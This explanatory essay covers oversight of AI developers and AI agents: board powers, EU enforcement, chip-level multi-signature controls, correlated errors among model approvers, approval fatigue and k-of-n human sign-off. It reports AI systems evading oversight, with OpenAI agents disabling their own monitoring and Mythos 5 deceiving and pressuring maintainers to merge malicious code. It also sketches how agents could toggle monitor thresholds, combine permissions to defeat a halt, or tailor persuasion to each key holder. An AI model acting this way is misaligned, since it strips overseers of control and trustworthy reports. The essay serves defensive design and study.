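A non-profit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, four of the directors used the strongest power a board has, dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they lost that power within a week. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details.

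Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

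OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody had changed the board's rules or outvoted it. But the employees, who accounted for most of the company's value, could leave. The directors made this worse by not explaining their decision, since employees who did not know the reasons had little cause to support it. An outside body with a veto therefore also needs to be able to explain in public why it used that veto.

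The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Employees might react differently if directors delayed one release and published the test results that worried them. But investors and staff would again lose money, and could again threaten to leave.

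In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

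The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one the company's risk thresholds would allow. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide first, and the committee is meant to step in only when it disagrees. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring.

Formally, this gives the Foundation more authority than any evaluator has. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board (Kolter was an exception), so an executive who misled one board would probably mislead both. Most of the Foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares, so halting a valuable model would leave it with less money to give away. The two attorneys general can enforce the concessions, and neither OpenAI nor its investors can dismiss the attorneys general.

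### Powers that a company cannot revoke

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can evaluate the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

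Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, but they cannot end the Commission's access just because they dislike a report. The Commission can also send in evaluators that a company would not have chosen. METR already has a small contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. An evaluator working under the Commission's authority would not depend on a developer's invitation in the same way.

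The Commission's authority depends on the European market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission may have no authority over a model that exists only inside a laboratory in San Francisco. A company could also withhold a product from Europe, though it would lose many customers. The Commission also has its own political interests. It might be lenient with a developer to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, or harsh with one to help a European competitor.

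| Outsider | Powers | Appointed by | Financial position | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | See; publish, with redactions | Anthropic | Donations and free use of models | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | See selected material; publish on released models, with redactions | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | See through briefings; veto some reports and reviewers; elect directors | Existing trustees | Trustees have no stake in Anthropic | A large majority of stockholders |
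| OpenAI Foundation | See, veto and stop; appoint directors | Its own board | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI | The attorneys general can enforce its duties |
| European Commission | See, publish, restrict and withdraw | EU governments and Parliament | Public money | EU courts, or Parliament by dismissing the Commission |

The outsiders who see daily work most closely have the weakest powers, while the Commission has the strongest powers but is furthest from that work. They could help one another if embedded evaluators were allowed to report to a regulator in confidence. The evaluators would not need a veto of their own, because the regulator could act on their evidence. Transluce's agreement applies the same idea, since its full report goes to the committee that can halt a release. Anthropic, by contrast, refused to show METR's evidence to a parliamentary committee.

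### Chips that need several governments' signatures

A regulator's authority stops at its border, and governments may not trust one another to restrain their own developers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose building enforcement into the chips that train and run AI models. A second processor, sealed with each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would check how the owner was using the chip and could block forbidden uses. A rule might limit the size of a training run. The chip could prove that it was following the rules without revealing the model or the data.

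Governments would probably need to change such rules as AI develops, so the processor would accept signed updates. If one country held the signing key, others would fear that it could switch off their computers or exempt its own. The processor could instead require signatures from several governments, which is a k-of-n threshold with countries as the key holders.

Suppose five governments hold keys, and each independently refuses an update 20% of the time. If all five must sign, 33% of updates pass, compared with 74% under a 4-of-5 rule and 94% under a 3-of-5 rule. But governments rarely decide independently. If three of the five are close allies, a 3-of-5 rule lets them rewrite the rules against the other two. Rivals are therefore likely to insist that each camp agree. With two camps that each refuse 20% of the time, 64% of updates would pass in ordinary years, and perhaps none during a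 crisis.

The designers would need to decide in advance what happens during a deadlock. If the old rules stay in force, a government that benefits from them can keep them by refusing to sign new ones. If the chips stop working when the rules expire, any government able to block renewal can threaten to shut down data centres around the world, including those that run hospitals' systems. The designers might choose a middle option that lets the chips keep running existing models after a deadlock but not train large new ones.

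The hospital lets one person tighten oversight because doing so by mistake does limited damage. Governments could not safely copy that rule, since restricting a rival's chips might itself be an attack. Repairs would also be difficult, because a government already using a flaw to evade the limits could delay the update that fixed it.

Signatures would also leave the hardware open to tampering. A chip's owner could spend months in a private laboratory trying to open the enclosure, and a manufacturer could build in a hidden way around the rules. Governments would have to inspect factories and test randomly chosen chips. Requiring several signatures would protect the rules only if the hardware enforced them, so a single chipmaker could still cause the system to fail for every country involved.

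### Separating the model from authority over it

Customers could take some authority without waiting for a treaty or a regulator. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that customers should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wants companies to treat an AI model like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control.

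The customer would decide what the model can reach and do, using controls outside the model that it cannot change. Every important action would leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. No model would check its own work, and an authorised person could always halt a model mid-task. Nadella warns that using one model to watch another may only produce "nested black boxes", so he wants ordinary software with predictable rules to enforce the limits.

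Microsoft would benefit if customers followed this advice. It sells software for managing identities, permissions and logs, offers models from several suppliers through its cloud service, and owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring. If customers bought the model from one firm and the controls from another, many would probably buy the controls from Microsoft. Most of what Nadella recommends is long-established security practice, and Microsoft's interest doesn't make him wrong, but the supplier of the controls deserves as much suspicion as the supplier of the model. The attackers who erased Stryker's devices used Microsoft's own administration software.

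For the hospital group, following Nadella's advice would mean not letting the company that supplies the assistant control the alarm threshold, the log or the stop button. The group has done part of this by buying the monitor from another company. But Microsoft could still defeat every check if the assistant runs in its cloud, the key holders log in through its identity service, and it stores the log. The patient-safety body should use a separate login service and keep its copy of the log with another company.

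The group's authority would also be limited to its own systems. It could stop its assistant and refuse an update, but it could not inspect how the supplier trained the model or prevent the supplier from selling the same faulty version to other hospitals. It would still depend on evaluators, the supplier's board and regulators for that.

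## AI agents as administrators and as approvers

The rules for the hospital's seven powers are written for human administrators and approvers, but organisations have begun to give both jobs to AI agents. An agent can create accounts, decide which programs run on which servers, edit a monitor's settings and approve requests from other agents. With an administrator's permissions, it can do everything the dishonest administrator did, and some of the usual safeguards work less well against an agent than against a person.

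### When the administrator is an agent

The dishonest administrator left the alarm threshold at 95 for a whole weekend. An agent could instead raise it for the two seconds one draft takes to pass, then restore it, and do this hundreds of times a night. A safety officer who checked the setting every morning would always find it at 70. The hospital would have to block such changes in advance or record each one somewhere the agent cannot reach.

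Several agents may also be copies of one model. If three copies manage the hospital's accounts, servers and monitor settings under separate names and passwords, an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the others, because the shared model is a common cause of failure. An agent may also face little risk of being reported if its approver is a copy of itself.

An agent may weaken oversight during ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents did this to the company's own safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

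Agents often inherit their permissions from whoever starts them. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage involving an engineer and Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally have required. Amazon said the outage affected a single service, and blamed the engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions instead of the AI. That may be right, but an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also gets any that the engineer was not meant to have.

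Amazon has since made "peer review" mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. If another agent can be the peer, the value of the review depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes.

### Do several models count as several key holders?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on another. It also compared 20 models' ratings with human ratings of how well résumés fitted various jobs.

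When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average across pairs. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

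Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer to 1.3% of the questions. With a matching rate of 60% when both are wrong, the figure is 2.4%. That still assumes they fail on the same questions no more often than chance, because Kim and colleagues' matching rate does not measure how often two models fail at once. Random guessing also understates how often wrong answers would match anyway, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

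Similar models may also rate one another too highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of similarity. The measure is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and rises as their mistakes overlap more.

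They then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a model made by Meta, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

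Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it causes the lenient marking. Still, a hospital that bought its assistant and its monitor from different companies could not assume that the monitor would notice the assistant's mistakes.

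### Being wrong at the same time

An approver answers only yes or no, so two approvers who are both wrong always agree. The important figure is how often all the approvers accept a bad request, and studies from 2026 come closer to measuring it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority opinion of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the best single model was as accurate as the majority vote of all nine. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements, since many of the sentences were ambiguous.

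In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would look like shared errors. But Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. An organisation that tests its approvers two at a time may therefore underestimate how often they all fail, and should count those cases directly.

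Voting did not solve the problem in a test of legal knowledge either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

The closest match to a pair of approvers comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If each approver wrongly accepts a share p of bad requests, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept a bad request is

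$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

One method of reading the models' internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those correlations to hypothetical approvers that each let through 10% of bad requests, except in the last row.

| Approvers | Correlation | Bad requests that get through |
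|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 10% |
| Two models from one family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Two models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Two independent approvers | 0 | 1% |
| Two models from one family, each with half the error rate | 0.36 | 2.0% |

A second model is clearly worth having, but it provides much less protection than a second independent key holder. Choosing it from another family helps less than choosing more accurate models. In the measured data, mixing families helped even less. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the hospital would learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

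Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The hospital could give both approvers a statement and its opposite, such as "this dose is above the limit" and "this dose is not above the limit". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. The test misses the more dangerous errors, in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

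None of these studies included an attacker, so they may understate the danger of shared mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's random test cases may have. Two models from different companies may also depend on the same cloud provider or read the same false record, just as Bybit's signers all relied on one website.

### Reviewing permissions as a group

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analysed a five-agent system by hand and found that no single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop, but 10 of the 31 possible groups could. They invented the system, wrote no code and ran no experiment, so the result concerns what a set of permissions allows, not how real agents behave. It also cannot be used to estimate how common such groups are.

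Suppose one agent in the hospital maintains the staff rota, and another gives an approver's account to anyone whom the rota lists as a pharmacist. Each permission is sensible on its own, but together they let the two agents create an approver's account for a pharmacist who does not exist. If the personnel department authorised the first agent and IT authorised the second, both departments may miss the problem.

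Checking every group separately soon becomes impractical, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Sahoo and Shenk's analysis suggests that if the rules do not depend on which agent acts, a group can do exactly what one agent with all the group's permissions could do. The hospital can therefore check what a single agent with every agent's permissions could do. If that agent could create an approver or silence the monitor, the hospital should remove a permission or require a person's approval at that step.

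The hospital could also make the rules depend on who acts. For instance, it could bar an agent that had changed the rota from requesting anything that relied on the change. This is *separation of duty*, and it requires an organisation to divide work among several agents. It raises the number of agents that must fail together, though a large enough group could still get round it.

A review should begin with the system as it is today, including old exemptions and accounts that nobody has closed, because any of these may let an agent take a step that would otherwise need permission. Ronin's attackers used a permission that should have ended months earlier.

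The method works only within one organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. If the hospital's agents order updates from a supplier's agents, neither side can see the full list of permissions. The hospital can still refuse to count anything from outside as an approval.

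### A halt that only named people can lift

An agent that has been stopped should not be able to restart itself. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a way to leave that decision to people. For the hospital's assistant, it would work like this:

1. Software measures how far the assistant's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. It tries to recover from a brief deviation automatically, but a lasting one halts the assistant until someone decides what to do.
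2. The system compiles a record with the time, the cause, the size of the drift, a hash of the assistant's earlier actions and a unique number.
3. A registered person adds a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, along with the reasons and the scope of the decision.
4. That person signs the record and the decision together, so nobody can later attach the signature to different evidence.
5. For serious decisions, the rule can require signatures from k different people on the same text. The assistant resumes only if enough of them are valid.

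The assistant cannot produce these signatures because it does not have the private keys. It also cannot add a signer who would favor it, because changing the list of registered people requires a signed decision too.

Fernandez ran 7,000 tests of the version that needs several signers, and the software gave the expected result every time. In 2,000 of these tests, an attacker had one genuine key but needed two, and either forged the second signature or used the first one twice. A separate test showed why each record needs a unique number. The software accepted the same approval 1,000 times when it checked only that the approval was recent, but only once after Fernandez added a check on the number.

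The tests show that the software counts signatures correctly, but they cannot show that the signers decide well. Fernandez acknowledges this, calling the design "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". The record proves only who approved a decision. The signers also rely on evidence from the system that has just failed. If that system reports a large drift as a small one, three honest key holders may release a dangerous assistant. At least one of them should check a sample of the assistant's recent drafts in a separate copy of the log before signing.

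### Approving without reading

A named signer who never reads the request adds little protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. More worryingly, Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that judged whether each command was safe blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

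Adding more tired people would not close that gap. If each independently catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, three together would still miss 65%. Adding one such person after the classifier would lower the overall miss rate only from 11% to 9.5%.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for several of its subscription plans. On this evidence, the classifier judges routine commands better than a person who has already approved fifty of them. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. Engineers protecting their own systems may also be more careful than testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment.

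Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, so they are in one trust domain, and they may have the same blind spots if they are built on similar models. The 89% figure measures how well the classifier recognises a prepared set of dangerous commands, not what would happen if someone had tampered with both models.

People seem to review proposals better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, though they approve nearly all of its individual requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. The hospital could let a model screen routine changes and reserve its key holders for decisions that loosen oversight, such as raising the alarm threshold or granting an exemption.

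### When the requester is persuasive

A key holder with plenty of time may still make the wrong decision if the requesting agent argues well. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model invented people to support its request, pressed the project's maintainer to approve it and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. Nobody had told it to do this. The attempt failed because people were vigilant.

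One failed attempt doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who were given an incentive to persuade, but changing someone's opinion in an experiment is different from getting a security engineer to approve dangerous code. They also asked eight researchers to rank, by risk, five scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone at an AI company to weaken control over AI. The researchers disagreed so much that nearly every scenario received every rank.

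Persuasion is a particular problem for a k-of-n rule because an agent can prepare a different argument for each of the hospital's five key holders. It might tell the pharmacist that the monitor produces too many false alarms and tell the nurse that the doctors have already agreed. If it has a 30% chance of persuading each of them independently, it has a 16% chance of persuading at least three. The chance is higher if every refusal teaches it how to approach the next person.

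The hospital could require every request to go to all five key holders in the same words. A program other than the agent could calculate how many drafts would no longer reach a pharmacist. The key holders should decide before they learn how the others voted, and take their questions to a colleague instead of the agent. Levy and colleagues also mention filters that paraphrase an AI system's messages, which may make them less persuasive. These measures would make it harder for an agent to invent support or tailor its pressure to each key holder, but an honest-looking request based on false data could still succeed.

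### What varied models and short-lived permissions add

Supporters of using several models can fairly argue that partial independence is better than none. Chen found that a varied set of models beat repeated answers from a single model when the groups were of equal quality. Kohli's nine judges were worth more than two independent votes, although the first five provided about 90% of that value.

The benefit also depends on how an organisation combines the answers. A majority vote overrides a single model that detects a problem the others miss. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, even though the majority vote did worse than the best model. The hospital could use these differences between models by sending a request to a person whenever any model flags it.

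This rule would create a lot of work for people. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, so the other 681 would have gone to someone for review. Of the 319 that passed, 29 would still have been wrong. The rule might suit the few requests a month that loosen oversight, but using it for routine changes would soon cause the same fatigue as Claude Code's permission requests.

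Adding a check that is not a language model may help more than adding another model. For example, an ordinary program could block any blood-thinner dose above a fixed limit for the patient's kidney function, and no persuasive explanation would change the result. The program would miss unusual dangers that a model might recognise, and someone could set the limit wrongly.

Short-lived permissions also make stolen credentials harder to use. If an agent can change the monitor's settings only during one hour a week, a thief who steals its credentials at a random moment has less than a 1% chance of being able to change them immediately. Expiry also removes forgotten permissions before they can combine with newer ones. But it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission while it is valid, and an hour can be plenty of time for a program, since the thieves who emptied Drift needed about 12 minutes.

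An agent's permission should therefore cover one exact change, as a key holder's approval does. Sahoo and Shenk recommend that the holder of an emergency role should need someone else to renew it. If the agent could renew its own permission every hour, the time limit would offer no protection.
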